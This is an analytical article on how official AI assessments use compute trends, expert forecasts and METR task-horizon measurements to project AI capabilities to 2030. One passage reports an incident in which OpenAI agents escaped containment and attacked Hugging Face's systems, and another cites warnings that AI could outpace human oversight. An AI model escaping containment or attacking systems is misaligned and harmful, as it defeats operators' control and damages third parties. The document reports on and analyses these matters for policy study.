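# Trend extrapolations, expert surveys and forecasts as evidence in government AI assessments

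## What official AI assessments are and how they talk about the future

Official assessments of artificial intelligence (AI) are reports that a government or an intergovernmental body commissions or publishes on what AI systems can do and what risks they bring. Ministers and officials use them when deciding on laws, budgets and safety rules. These decisions take effect over years, so an assessment that covered only the present would be of limited use. Test results can support claims about today's systems, but claims about 2028 or 2030 need forward-looking evidence, meaning any data, judgement or model used to support a statement about the future. For AI, this mostly means curves fitted to past measurements, surveys of specialists, panels of forecasters, and detailed descriptions of possible futures.

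### Five documents and their mandates

The best known of these assessments is the International AI Safety Report, a review of research on general-purpose AI (systems that can do many kinds of task). The governments at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, requested it. The first edition came out in January 2025, two shorter Key Updates followed that autumn, and Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote the second edition. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, published the paper *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* in February 2026.

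Two British bodies publish their own assessments. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, tests leading AI models. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* (2025) describes the December 2025 report as the institute's first public overview of the field. The Government Office for Science, the office of the government's chief scientific adviser, published *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) in June. The newest body, the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), consists of 40 scientists and experts and released a *Preliminary Report* in July.

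| Document | Who commissioned it | Task | Time limits | Policy advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report, second edition | UK Government, on the mandate of the Bletchley summit | Synthesise research on capabilities, emerging risks and risk management | Evidence published before December 2025; looks ahead to 2030 | Makes no specific recommendations |
| OECD paper | The OECD itself | Provide a baseline for analysing future developments | Looks ahead to 2030 | Aims to inform policy decisions |
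| Frontier AI Trends Report | AISI, a part of the UK government | Bring together the results of government-led tests | Two years of testing; what systems can and cannot do now | Government uses it to inform policy |
| AI Scenarios 2030 | Government Office for Science, with AISI and its parent department | Give departments several futures against which to test their plans | Outcomes by 2030 | "Not a statement of policy" |
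| UN panel's Preliminary Report | UN General Assembly, resolution 79/325 of 2025 | Document scientific consensus and disagreement for member states | Best evidence at the time of publication | "Policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive" |

The bodies in the table share people and sources. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs the Safety Report and co-chairs the UN panel, and two other panel members, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, were senior advisers to the Safety Report. AISI houses the Safety Report's secretariat, according to PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), and it also helped to produce the government's scenarios. The Safety Report includes the OECD's scenarios, and the Government Office for Science cites the Safety Report. When two of these documents agree about the future,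 their agreement is weak confirmation, because their authors have often read the same studies and are sometimes the same people.

The Government Office for Science drew up an earlier set of scenarios in 2023 but did not publish it until April 2025. A quantity that doubles every seven months grows about elevenfold in two years, so even a careful description of the near future can be out of date by the time it is published. The UN panel has planned for such delays. It must report every year, as L’Express' *Rapport de l’ONU sur l’IA* notes, and the United Nations (2026) announced shorter thematic briefs alongside a first comprehensive report in 2027.

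Three of the five documents explicitly rule out making policy, but this limit is hard to observe. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI comes close to a recommendation when it writes that realising the opportunities of AI safely "requires dedicated investments and policies to incentivize equitable access". But a body that may not argue for a particular law influences policy mainly through its description of what is coming, so the exact wording of that description matters a good deal.

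### The evidence dilemma

The Safety Report justifies looking ahead with what it calls the "evidence dilemma". Bengio and colleagues argue that AI capabilities change quickly, while evidence about their effects on society takes time to collect and assess. A government that acts too early may entrench ineffective or harmful measures, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed.

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI uses the same name for a slightly different problem. It says policymakers need evidence for their decisions but may get it only after the moment to decide has passed. This version explicitly covers only the risk of waiting. A government can also make a mistake by trusting a wrong projection and building an expensive, useless rule on it, which the UN wording covers only by implication when it says decisions should be informed. The Safety Report's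 version is the better guide to how much forward-looking evidence a report should use, because it covers both the error of waiting too long and the error of acting on bad evidence.

Neither version specifies how good the evidence has to be. As a rough comparison, suppose a precaution costs *C*, the harm it would prevent costs *L*, and *p* is the probability that the harm comes if nobody acts. On average, the precaution is worth its cost when *p* × *L* is greater than *C*, that is, when *p* is greater than *C*/*L*. If the harm is twenty times as costly as the precaution, a probability above 5% is enough. A government can therefore reasonably act on evidence that is far from proof. It still needs some idea of *p*, or at least of whether it is above or below 5%, and official statements about the future differ greatly in how much they reveal about *p*.

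Evidence on *p* is also scarcest for the risks that the Safety Report now concentrates on. The Safety Report describes the evidence on harms from AI-generated media and on cybersecurity vulnerabilities as robust. For risks that depend on future capabilities, the evidence comes from modelling exercises, controlled laboratory studies and theoretical analysis. The 2025 edition also covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, for which there is plenty of present-day data. The 2026 edition drops these and covers only "emerging risks", those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, so it depends more on forward-looking evidence. It therefore adds capability forecasts, developed with the Forecasting Research Institute, and the OECD's scenarios. Bengio writes in the foreword that these additions are meant to help policymakers understand the range of potential outcomes.

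### One claim about 2030 in four forms

A statement about the future can take four forms, which are easy to confuse because they often use the same numbers. A trend extrapolation continues a curve fitted to past data beyond the last data point. A conditional projection has the form "if this trend continues, then X by year Y", without stating how likely the condition is. A forecast gives the likelihood of an event by a given date or the expected value of a quantity. A scenario is a coherent description of one future that its authors present as plausible, usually without a probability.

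AI agents are systems that plan and act towards a goal using the tools available to them. The research organisation METR measures their task horizon, which is the length of task an agent can complete at a stated success rate. Task length is measured by the time a skilled human needs. The Government Office for Science gives METR's figure for software engineering tasks in February 2026 as 12 hours, at a success rate of around 50%. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI cites a finding that the length of certain software tasks leading systems can complete has doubled every four to seven months. If the horizon kept doubling every seven months, it would double just under seven times between February 2026 and February 2030, reaching about 1,400 hours (12 × 2^(48/7)), or roughly eight months of full-time work.

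| Form | The claim | What the reader still has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Trend extrapolation | The curve of the task horizon, extended to February 2030, reaches about 1,400 hours. | Whether the curve will hold, and whether the test tasks resemble real work |
| Conditional projection | If the task horizon goes on doubling every seven months, AI agents will complete software tasks of about 1,400 hours half the time by February 2030. | How likely the condition is |
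| Forecast | The probability that the task horizon reaches 1,400 hours by February 2030 is 30%. | Whether the forecaster deserves trust |
| Scenario | In 2030 software firms hand AI agents projects that would occupy a programmer for most of a year, and a few engineers check the results. | How likely this future is, and which parts of it matter |

The 30% is an arbitrary figure for the example. The 1,400 hours is almost as unreliable, because it depends heavily on the assumed doubling time. If the doubling time is four months instead of seven, the same calculation gives about 49,000 hours, or roughly 25 years of work. Four and seven months are the two ends of the range the UN panel cites, and their results for 2030 differ by a factor of 35.

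The conditional projection is more careful than the bare extrapolation in one respect, because it makes its assumption explicit. But if the condition simply restates the trend, the projection is arithmetic and cannot turn out false. If the horizon reaches only 200 hours by 2030, for example, the doubling has not continued, so the projection is not wrong. Its only information is the implied suggestion that the condition is reasonable to assume. The projection shows a government what follows if the trend holds, but the cost comparison above also requires the probability that it holds, which the government must find elsewhere.

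The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI projects that, if the rate of improvement continues, agents will "soon" complete tasks that take human programmers days or weeks. The projection gives no date or success rate, and it omits a limit in the underlying finding, which concerns "certain software tasks". By METR's figure, agents could already complete tasks longer than a working day, with a 50% success rate, five months before the panel published. The projection was therefore extrapolating mainly at its upper end, to tasks that take weeks.

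Only the forecast gives *p* directly. It is also the only form that allows a fair test of its author over time, because events to which a good forecaster gives a 30% chance should happen about 30% of the time. A scenario conveys much less about probability, only that its authors think the future it describes is possible enough to prepare for. The Government Office for Science calls its scenarios tools, not predictions, and puts estimates of their likelihood outside the scope of the work. Yet the key findings in the same document include forecasts made in words instead of numbers, such as that "AI capabilities will continue to increase" and that by 2030 systems "will likely operate even more autonomously".

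Recent official statements mix the forms further. On 29 November 2026 the AI Security Institute (2026) wrote to the British Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, about the use of AI to develop the next generation of AI. Burnham read a passage from the letter to a parliamentary committee, as reported in The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. In it, the institute wrote "we believe, though remain highly uncertain", and claimed that "on the current course" the progress of AI could outstrip people's means of supervising and controlling it. The passage includes a condition ("on the current course"), a possibility ("could") and a remark about the institute's confidence, but no date or probability. In 10 Downing Street's press release, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, the Prime Minister's version is that the world "is approaching a dangerous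 tipping point". This version omits all three hedges. Using three in one sentence probably makes them easier to drop, since nobody can tell which one matters most.

Two days after the letter, the same institute (AISI) wrote in a blog post on tests of two OpenAI models that there was "no evidence to suggest that this acceleration in cyber capabilities will slow down". The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test* quoted this remark, which is a trend extrapolation phrased as a lack of evidence for change. That lack of evidence would support continued acceleration only if a slowdown normally showed signs in advance, and AISI's quoted words give no reason to think so. The letter, as summarized by Inc. Russia, names several things that could slow AI development as a whole: scarce computing power, a shortage of new training data, and models' inability to interpret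 ambiguous results on their own. The letter and the blog post address different questions, so they do not contradict each other outright, but the blog post alone would give readers too firm an impression that the acceleration will continue.

### What "admissible" can mean, and four uses of evidence

Official AI assessments have no equivalent of a court's rules of evidence, which decide what a jury may hear. The introduction to the 2026 Safety Report sets a cut-off date and promises "a broad range of scientific, technical, and socioeconomic evidence", but it gives no test that a forecast must pass before the report can rely on it. The report's writers had full discretion over the content, which went through several rounds of outside review. The UN panel had the same discretion, and describes its text as a broad consensus that no member has to endorse on every point. The clearest exclusion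 in the five documents is the Government Office for Science's decision to leave out likelihoods.

When an assessment has no rule for excluding doubtful evidence, it tends to include that evidence with a caveat. AISI's letter, for example, uses figures from OpenAI and Anthropic on how much of the companies' research AI now does. These include Anthropic's estimate that its Claude models did most of the work in 26% of its research tasks in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. According to Inc. Russia, the letter also acknowledges that many of the statistics rest on the developers' internal assessments. A court might have refused such figures from an interested party, but without them a government adviser would have had almost no data on the question. Using the figures and disclosing their origin was sensible, provided that the conclusions are no stronger than the source supports.

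"Admissible" can therefore only describe practice here. Evidence is admissible in an assessment if the authors rely on it for a statement about the future, whether or not they were right to do so. They may rely on it to different degrees, by basing a headline finding on it, supporting a conditional projection with it, or using it to illustrate a scenario, or they may leave it out. None of the five bodies sorts its evidence this way. These categories are for comparing the bodies, and some cases are borderline.

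The 2026 Safety Report bases one of its headline claims on trends. In the executive summary, Bengio and colleagues state that the course of AI progress through 2030 is uncertain, but that current trends "are consistent with continued improvement". This claim is modest, perhaps too modest to be of much help, since the same paragraph allows that progress could slow or plateau, continue at its current rate, or accelerate dramatically, and past trends are consistent with all of these. The report also uses the OECD's scenarios to illustrate the range of plausible outcomes. Readers can spot evidence that a report leaves out only if its authors announce the omission or another body has used the same material.

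Official assessments can use the same measurement for different purposes. METR's work on task length supports a conditional projection in the UN panel's summary. The Government Office for Science presents it as background in an introduction and mentions early signs of a rise to tasks lasting weeks. It then cautions that the measure is specific to certain tasks, assumes only partial reliability and does not imply equal autonomy in the real world. The Safety Report makes a similar finding about the present, that agents can "reliably" complete some programming tasks that take a human about half an hour. The British scenarios, published four months later, give a figure of 12 hours. Newer models explain only part of this 24-fold difference, because the 12-hour figure is based on a success rate of around 50% and the half-hour figure on an evidently stricter standard.

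A single event can also serve as evidence about the future. The UN panel devoted its first thematic report, of 21 September 2026, to an incident in which AI agents from OpenAI escaped their containment and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to ABC Color's *El jaqueo de OpenAI a Hugging Face refleja pérdida de control* (2026), the panel took the case as a reason to doubt that operators can keep control of future agents that plan better or run for longer without supervision. In a statement reproduced in Hindustan Times' *UN panel raises questions about the way AI models are currently trained*, Bengio said that a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allows it had come together "in a real system, not a laboratory". The incident is strong evidence that such a failure can happen, which earlier reports could support only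 with experiments and theory. One incident gives hardly any basis for estimating how often such failures will happen, so the panel expressed doubt about future agents without predicting how often or when they will escape control.

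## Trends in computing power as evidence

Computing power, or compute, is one of the best-measured inputs to AI development, and it has grown fairly steadily for more than a decade. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Models with more training compute have usually performed better, so official assessments use projections of compute to project indirectly what AI systems will be able to do.

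A projection of AI capabilities from trends in computing power assumes that training compute will keep growing, which depends on power stations, chip factories and investors. It also assumes that this growth will keep making models more capable, which depends on how machine learning works. A government could have good evidence for one assumption and hardly any for the other.

Most of the compute figures in the official reports come from one research organisation, Epoch AI, which collects data on AI models, chips and data centres. The writing group for Bengio and colleagues' Safety Report included an Epoch AI researcher, Anson Ho, and the OECD report uses many of the same estimates, so the two reports are not independent evidence on compute.

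### Estimating compute that developers keep secret

Analysts have two standard ways to estimate training compute. One starts from the hardware:

compute = number of chips × training time × peak speed per chip × share of peak speed achieved

Meta's model Llama 3.1 405B is a useful example because the main inputs are public. According to Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030* (2024), Meta trained it for 72 days on 16,000 Nvidia H100 chips, each capable of about 10^15 operations per second. At full speed the chips would have performed about 10^26 operations. Epoch AI puts the actual total at 4 × 10^25, so the chips averaged about 40% of their peak speed.

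The other method starts from the model. Training takes about six operations per parameter (an adjustable number in the model) for each token (a word or piece of a word in the training data). A model with 405 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens, about the size of the largest datasets known in 2024, therefore takes about 3.6 × 10^25 operations. The two results are within about 10% of each other.

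When a developer has not disclosed a model's training compute, analysts must guess at least one of these inputs. They may have press reports about the size of a cluster, for instance, but must assume how long the run lasted and how efficiently the chips worked. The figure for OpenAI's GPT-4, the usual reference point in this literature, is one such estimate, which Epoch AI calls "likely around" 2 × 10^25. Epoch AI's counts of large models leave out any that have not been publicly announced or whose compute it cannot estimate.

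Analysts estimate a growth rate by plotting the logarithm of compute against release date and fitting a straight line. A quantity that multiplies by the same factor every year is a straight line on this plot, and the slope gives the factor. For example, a slope of 0.7 per year on a base-10 scale means growth of about 5x a year, because 10^0.7 is about 5.

Errors in the estimates for single models have little effect on this rate. If the estimate at the end of a ten-year line were wrong by a factor of two, the annual growth factor would change by only 7% (2^(1/10) ≈ 1.07), even if the whole line tilted to pass through the wrong point. The choice of models and starting year probably matters more. Epoch AI used 4x a year in its 2024 study and 4–5x in later work, the OECD writes that compute "more than quadrupled" each year, and the Safety Report gives about 5x. Over five years, growth at 4x a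 year multiplies compute by 1,024, while growth at 5x multiplies it by 3,125.

### The Safety Report's 125-fold and 3,000-fold

Section 1.3 of the Safety Report, on capabilities by 2030, gives two figures for the growth of training compute. In the key information box, Bengio and colleagues write that forecasts suggest it could grow 125-fold by 2030 without hitting hard limits in energy, chips or data. In the main text, they write that if growth of 5x a year continues until 2030, developers could train the largest models with roughly 3,000 times more compute than today. At 5x a year, compute grows 125-fold in three years and 3,125-fold in five.

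For the larger figure, Bengio and colleagues cite Epoch AI's web page on machine learning trends and a 2024 article by Sevilla and Roldán, whose title gives the growth rate as 4–5x per year. Five years of growth at the top of that range gives a 3,125-fold increase. The box gives no citation for the 125-fold figure, so its origin is unclear.

The figure in the box could reflect three years of growth at 5x a year, but then the period would have to start in 2027 or end in 2028. It could also reflect five years at about 2.6x. That is close to the 2.5x annual growth Epoch AI found in the performance of leading AI supercomputers, though a machine's performance is a different quantity from the compute used in a training run. Or the figure may be a cautious minimum, but that is hard to square with the statement two pages later that compute could continue growing at current rates without fundamental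 bottlenecks, since current rates lead to the larger figure. The two figures cannot be reconciled as estimates of the same quantity over the same period. Of the two, readers can check the 3,000-fold figure, but policymakers who read only the box will see a number 25 times smaller.

A third candidate is Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a 2025 report commissioned by Google DeepMind. It projects that the largest models of 2030 will have 1,000 times the compute of today's largest, which matches growth of 4x a year. This projection also fits the other evidence better. Epoch AI's 2024 study projected a run 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's by 2030. A run 1,000 times smaller would use 2 × 10^26 operations, which agrees with the Safety Report's remark that the largest runs have now likely exceeded 10^26.

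The Safety Report is just as loose about algorithmic efficiency, meaning how little compute a model needs to reach a given performance. The main text cites a 2024 study which found that efficiency had improved roughly 2–6x per year. The box turns this into a projection that training methods will use compute two to six times more efficiently each year, although the main text adds that experts disagree about how long the gains can last. The range also compounds to very different totals, because over five years efficiency would grow 32-fold at 2x a year and 7,776-fold at 6x.

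Later in the section, Bengio and colleagues write that progress "at the upper bound of current estimates" would let models match today's capabilities with 10–100 times less compute by 2030. Over five years, this is only 1.6–2.5x a year, near the lower bound of those estimates. The OECD is clearer. It reports, from the same 2024 study, that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved roughly every eight months between 2012 and 2023, or about 2.8x a year, and it says the conditions for this pace to continue are uncertain. It also notes that algorithmic progress may depend on growing compute. If so, multiplying the two growth rates overstates what is known, because it assumes that either could continue without the other.

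### Can the growth last until 2030?

A fitted line does not explain why growth should continue. The main attempt to explain it is a 2024 study by Sevilla and colleagues at Epoch AI, which the OECD and the Safety Report both use. The study extends the trend of 4x growth a year to 2030, which gives a training run of 2 × 10^29 operations, 10,000 times as many as GPT-4's. It then estimates the largest run that each of four physical limits would allow.

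| Limit in 2030 | Largest feasible run, as a multiple of GPT-4's |
|---|---|
| Power, on a single campus | 500 to 15,000 |
| Power, spread across the United States | 1,000 to 100,000 |
| Chip production | 5,000 to 250,000 |
| Training data | 3,000 to 10 million |
| Latency | 150,000 to 5 million |

The power estimate illustrates the method. Llama 3.1's cluster needed 27 megawatts. The projected run is 5,000 times larger, so it would need 135 gigawatts with the same technology. Sevilla and colleagues expect chips to become four times more energy-efficient, lower-precision arithmetic to double efficiency again, and training runs to last three times as long. Together, these changes would reduce the power needed by a factor of 24, to about 6 gigawatts.

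One forecast has US data centre capacity growing from about 40 to 90 gigawatts by 2030, with 30 of the 90 available for AI. It assumes that the largest company gets a third of this and can put 80% of its share into one training run, giving that run 8 gigawatts. No single site is likely to supply that much, so the company would have to link data centres in different regions.

Advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory are the bottlenecks for chips, and Sevilla and colleagues expect production to grow by 30% to 100% a year. The projected run needs almost 20 million chips equivalent to the H100, and their median estimate is that 100 million could be available for a single run. They estimate that the indexed web holds about 500 trillion tokens, some 30 times the largest known training set. Developers normally scale the model and the dataset together, so 30 times more data supports about 900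 times more compute. This would allow a run with only 4,000 times GPT-4's compute, so the projected run would also need images, video or synthetic data (text that AI models generate) to make up the difference.

Latency is the delay within each training step. A model must process one batch of data and update its parameters before starting the next, and larger batches reduce the number of steps only up to a point. The limit that latency places on training is far enough away to ignore until 2030.

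Sevilla and colleagues conclude that the run is likely to be technically feasible, which is reasonable as a central estimate. But the low ends of their ranges for power, chips and data are all below 10,000 times GPT-4's compute, so a low outcome for any one of the three would break the trend before 2030. The OECD reproduces the chart with its ranges and says that each prediction carries substantial uncertainty. It adds that runs of this size are unprecedented and could meet unexpected barriers, and lists cooling water as a further uncertainty. The Safety Report summarises the study less carefully. It says that chip production could allow a run with 100,000 times GPT-4's compute, about twice the study's median of 45,000, and omits the range.

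Epoch AI has since estimated that AI power demand now splits roughly equally between training, experiments and inference (running finished models for users), which reduces the margin. If the largest company could spare only a third of its capacity for one run, instead of 80%, it would have 3.3 gigawatts available instead of 8, well below the 6 the run needs. A company could postpone experiments to make room, but this would slow its research.

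The supply of chips is also growing more slowly than the computing power used in training runs. In *AI in 2030*, published in 2025, Epoch AI expects the total installed capacity of leading AI chips to grow 2.3x a year and says a frontier training run currently uses about 2.5% of it. In an October 2026 data insight, Epoch AI estimated that the computing power of newly sold AI chips had grown about 2.5x a year since 2024, so the 2025 estimate still looks about right.

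These numbers allow a rough test of the 3,000-fold figure. If the largest run grows 4x a year for five years while world chip capacity grows 2.3x a year, the run's share of that capacity rises from 2.5% to about 40%. At 5x a year it reaches 121%, more than all the chips in the world. If runs also keep getting 20% longer each year, as they have since 2010, the shares fall to about 16% and 49%, and a switch to lower-precision arithmetic could roughly halve them again. Sevilla and colleagues assumed that a single company might own 10% to 40% of the chips. Growth of 4x a year until 2030 therefore looks achievable, whereas 5x needs both longer runs and lower-precision arithmetic to fall within that range. The projection of 1,000 times today's compute is better supported than the Safety Report's 3,000.

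None of this shows that anyone will pay for the additional compute. The 2024 study does not cover investment decisions, and *AI in 2030* puts the cost of the necessary cluster at about 200 billion dollars. Bengio and colleagues make continued investment an explicit condition and call it a major reason why AI capabilities in the coming years are uncertain. They are right to stress it, because investors will keep paying only if larger models earn more money. The forecast that compute will grow therefore depends partly on the forecast that more compute will make models more capable.

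### From compute to capability

The link between compute and capability rests on scaling laws, which are regularities in how a model's error falls as its size, data and compute increase. In a common form, the error *L* depends on compute *C* as

*L* = *L*₀ + *a* × *C*^(−*b*)

where *L*₀ is the error that no amount of compute removes, and *a* and *b* are constants fitted to past training runs. Take *b* = 0.05 as an illustration. A thousand times more compute then reduces the removable part of the error by about 29%. For a language model this is the error in predicting the next token, and the formula has nothing to say about which new tasks a model with 29% less of it could do.

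The OECD describes scaling laws as trends observed in past data, "not immutable rules". It reports that theory can partly explain them but does not guarantee that further scaling will bring useful gains. Models might keep getting better at predicting their training data without getting better at anything of economic value. This caveat is sound, and more precise than a general warning about uncertainty, because it identifies how useful gains could fail to follow even if the scaling laws hold.

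Bengio and colleagues write that scaling laws predict technical measures and may break down beyond the range observed so far. They add that the laws have held across six orders of magnitude of model size, which suggests to them that the laws reflect fundamental properties of how neural networks learn. This is a fair reason to expect the curve to continue for a while, but it does not help much in predicting specific skills, which can appear suddenly. They give the example of adding large numbers, where performance jumped, rather than rising gradually with scale, once users prompted models to work step by step.

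Epoch AI argues that once scaling has substantially improved performance on a task, further scaling tends to improve it predictably. This supports projections for tests on which models are already improving, provided that the tests resemble real work. Epoch AI accepts that compute trends cannot be used to predict when AI will match a skilled human at every cognitive task, since nobody knows how much compute that would take or whether it would also need new algorithms.

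Two OpenAI models from 2025 suggest that training compute alone does not determine capability. OpenAI described GPT-4.5 as its largest model. The Safety Report says that OpenAI likely trained GPT-5, released later that year, with less compute, yet GPT-5 outperformed GPT-4.5 on a range of benchmarks, including one of PhD-level science questions.

The evidence about GPT-5's training compute is weak. The OECD says the figure is unknown and looks for clues in prices. OpenAI charged $150 per million output tokens for GPT-4.5 and $10 for GPT-5, which suggests a smaller model, but the OECD warns that prices may reflect commercial strategy as much as cost. Its detailed scores compare GPT-5 with the older GPT-4o, not with GPT-4.5. GPT-5 scored 99.6% on a high-school mathematics competition, against 42% for GPT-4o, and 86% on science questions, against 70%. Users voting on LMArena did not prefer GPT-5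 to GPT-4o or GPT-4.5, perhaps because they disliked its tone or rarely asked it hard technical questions.

Even if the Safety Report is right about the compute, the case does not refute scaling laws, because they describe what happens when developers train the same kind of model with more compute, and OpenAI had changed the method. Since 2024, developers have increasingly trained models to reason step by step, using problems with checkable answers, and have let them compute for longer before answering. A projection based on total training compute misses the gains from these methods. Slower growth in training compute would therefore be poor evidence that capabilities were about to stall, and continued growth does not guarantee that they will advance at the old pace.

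According to the OECD, the compute used to train models to reason has grown about 10x a year, but this pace would probably end around 2026, because reasoning training cannot use more compute than developers have for all training. After that, it could grow only as fast as total training compute, at about 4x a year. (The OECD's chart note implies an even faster start, since OpenAI claimed a tenfold increase between two models released four months apart.) Some of the progress of 2024 and 2025 may therefore have come from a one-time shift of resources. Projections that extend those years' capability gains to 2030 should allow for this.

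Compute projections are better evidence for planning infrastructure than for predicting what AI models will be able to do. In an evidence annex on compute, the UK government describes computing power as something the economy will need to train models and answer users' prompts, and warns that its scenario projections may change with further evidence. A plan for electricity and data centres requires an estimate of how much compute developers and users will want, but not of what a model trained with 1,000 times more compute could do.

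For capabilities, the UN panel's projection and the introduction to the British scenarios both start from task horizons rather than computing power. This avoids the uncertain step from compute to capability, because task length is itself a measure of capability. However, analysts can check a compute projection against planned factories and power stations, whereas for task length they have little to go on except the past trend.

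## Measurements of how long a task AI agents can complete

The official reports that project from task length rely on work by METR, except those of the AI Security Institute, which has its own series for cybersecurity. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) proposed the measure because ordinary AI tests were a poor way to follow progress over several years. Models soon reach the top score on a test, and scores on different tests are not comparable. Human working time provides a single scale, on which GPT-2 (2019) has a horizon of 2 seconds and o3 (2025) has one of about 110 minutes.

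### From timed tasks to a doubling time

Kwa and colleagues assembled 170 tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, that a computer can score. One task, which takes a person three seconds, is to say which of four files is a shell script. A 56-minute task is to write a program that converts data from one format to another, and an eight-hour task is to make a financial testing tool run 30 times faster. The longest task takes about 30 hours.

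METR contracted professionals with about five years of experience on average and timed them on the tasks. It used the geometric mean of the successful times as the length of each task. For 21 tasks, it had no successful times and used the researchers' own estimates.

AI agents then attempted each task about eight times. For each agent, Kwa and colleagues fitted a logistic curve, which can be written as

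*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

Here *p* is the probability that the agent succeeds, *t* is the time a human takes to do the task, and *h* and *β* are the two numbers to fit. When *t* equals *h*, the probability is one half, so *h* is the 50% horizon. The slope *β* determines how quickly the probability of success falls as tasks get longer. Setting *p* to 0.8 gives the 80% horizon, *h* × (1/4)^(1/*β*).

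OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, shows how the two horizons relate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a web page that METR updates with new measurements, gives GPT-5 a 50% horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. The OECD reports an 80% horizon of 26 minutes for the model. These figures imply a *β* of about 0.83. The curve predicts that GPT-5 will complete 98% of one-minute tasks and 26% of eight-hour tasks. The 99% horizon would be about half a minute, but METR does not publish horizons at that level. Measuring them would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

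The last step is to fit a straight line to the logarithms of the leading models' 50% horizons, as is done for training compute. Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. For the 80% horizon it was 204 days, so the stricter standard lowers the line without changing its slope much. GPT-5's 80% horizon is about a fifth as long as its 50% horizon, a difference of 2.4 doublings. At seven months per doubling, a projection for the 80% horizon reaches any given task length about 17 months later than one for the 50% horizon.

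Kwa and colleagues are more confident in the slope of the trend than in any single horizon, because an easy set of tasks would raise the estimates for all models together. Such an error also has a limited effect on projections. If every estimated horizon were ten times too long, models would reach a given horizon 3.3 doublings later than projected, or just under two years. An error in the doubling time matters more because it compounds over the length of the projection.

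Kwa and colleagues extended the trend line to a time horizon of one working month (167 hours). They chose a month partly because a new employee starts to be useful after about that long. Their central estimate for when AI agents will reach this horizon is mid-2029. The paper gives the range inconsistently, as mid-2028 to mid-2031 in the introduction and mid-2028 to mid-2030 in the discussion. Neither range accounts for the possibility that the trend changes or does not apply to real work, and Kwa and colleagues say that real forecasts will have larger errors.

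### The Safety Report's half an hour

The Safety Report's half-hour figure is an 80% horizon, which Bengio and colleagues say was under 10 minutes a year earlier. They adopt a doubling time of seven months, which multiplies the horizon by 3.3 in a year and would take it from 9 minutes to 30. If that rate continued, the horizon would grow from half an hour at the end of 2025 to about five hours at the end of 2027 and about 190 hours at the end of 2030.

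The Safety Report makes its projection conditional on the trend continuing. It also cautions that the result depends on the chosen success rate and that the test tasks are tidier than real work. METR's own evidence shows how much the last two caveats matter.

An 80% success rate is low for work that nobody checks. If a project has five half-hour steps and the agent has an 80% chance on each, independently of the others, it completes the whole project about a third of the time. The Safety Report's word for this standard, "reliably", is therefore too strong. An agent's chance of success also varies among tasks the length of its horizon. METR found that on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A user who learns which tasks are in the first group can get results far more reliable than the average.

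METR's tasks come with complete instructions and a clear test of success, while real work often depends on other people, earlier conversations and knowledge of an existing project. When Kwa and colleagues tried agents on problems from METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times longer than the staff who maintained it, and the agents' results matched the contractors' times. A task that takes a contractor four hours might therefore take a maintainer 13 to 48 minutes. The maintainers' times are the relevant ones for an employer who wants to know which tasks an agent could take over from its experienced programmers.

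The kind of task matters even more. In a note of 22 January 2026, METR (2026) reported horizons for visual computer use 40 to 100 times shorter than for software, partly because models perceive screens poorly. In the same note, one of the paper's main authors says he thinks many people overstate the precision of the measurements. He adds that a horizon is not the time an AI can work independently.

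Transformer's *Against the METR graph* is more critical, calling the tasks contrived and the human testers a very small, biased sample drawn from METR's peers. METR's figures support part of this, since most of the testers had attended one of the world's top 100 universities. But if the testers were faster than typical professionals by the same factor at every task length, the whole trend line would shift and the doubling time would stay the same. The doubling time would change only if that factor varied with task length, which is possible because few people have attempted the longest tasks.

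Kwa and colleagues scored their longer tasks on 16 features of "messiness", such as limited resources or a changing environment. Agents did worse on the messier tasks, but they improved at a similar rate on the messier and less messy tasks. This gives some support to the Safety Report's projection, though even the messier tasks were scored automatically, so the comparison could not cover work whose quality is a matter of judgement.

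### The OECD's four growth rules

Annex D of the OECD paper goes further than the Safety Report by extending the task horizon under four rules, one for each of the paper's scenarios. The chart starts from GPT-5's task horizon of 26 minutes at an 80% success rate and a doubling time of seven months. Under the first rule, growth stops after one more doubling. Under the second, each doubling takes 30% longer than the one before. Under the third, the doubling time stays the same, and under the fourth, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The paper assigns no probabilities to the scenarios and describes the extrapolations as one input among many.

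These rules are simple enough to work through. If the first doubling takes seven months and each later one takes *r* times as long as the previous one, then *n* doublings take

7 × (1 − *r*^*n*) / (1 − *r*) months

The value of *r* is 1.3 for the second rule and 0.9 for the fourth. (With a constant doubling time, *n* doublings take 7*n* months.) August 2025 to July 2030 is 59 months, which gives the following results.

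| Scenario | Rule | Doublings by July 2030 | 80% horizon in July 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Plateau at double the 2025 level | 1 | 52 minutes |
| Progress slows | Each doubling takes 30% longer | 4.8 | about 12 hours |
| Progress continues | Constant doubling time | 8.4 | about 150 hours |
| Progress accelerates | Each doubling takes 10% less time | 17.6 | about 84,000 hours |

The first three results are at least easy to interpret, although METR's 80% estimate for a model released in the month the paper came out was already above the plateau. The fourth is about 42 years of full-time work and is extremely sensitive to the date. If the date were one month later, in August 2030, the result would be about 157,000 hours.

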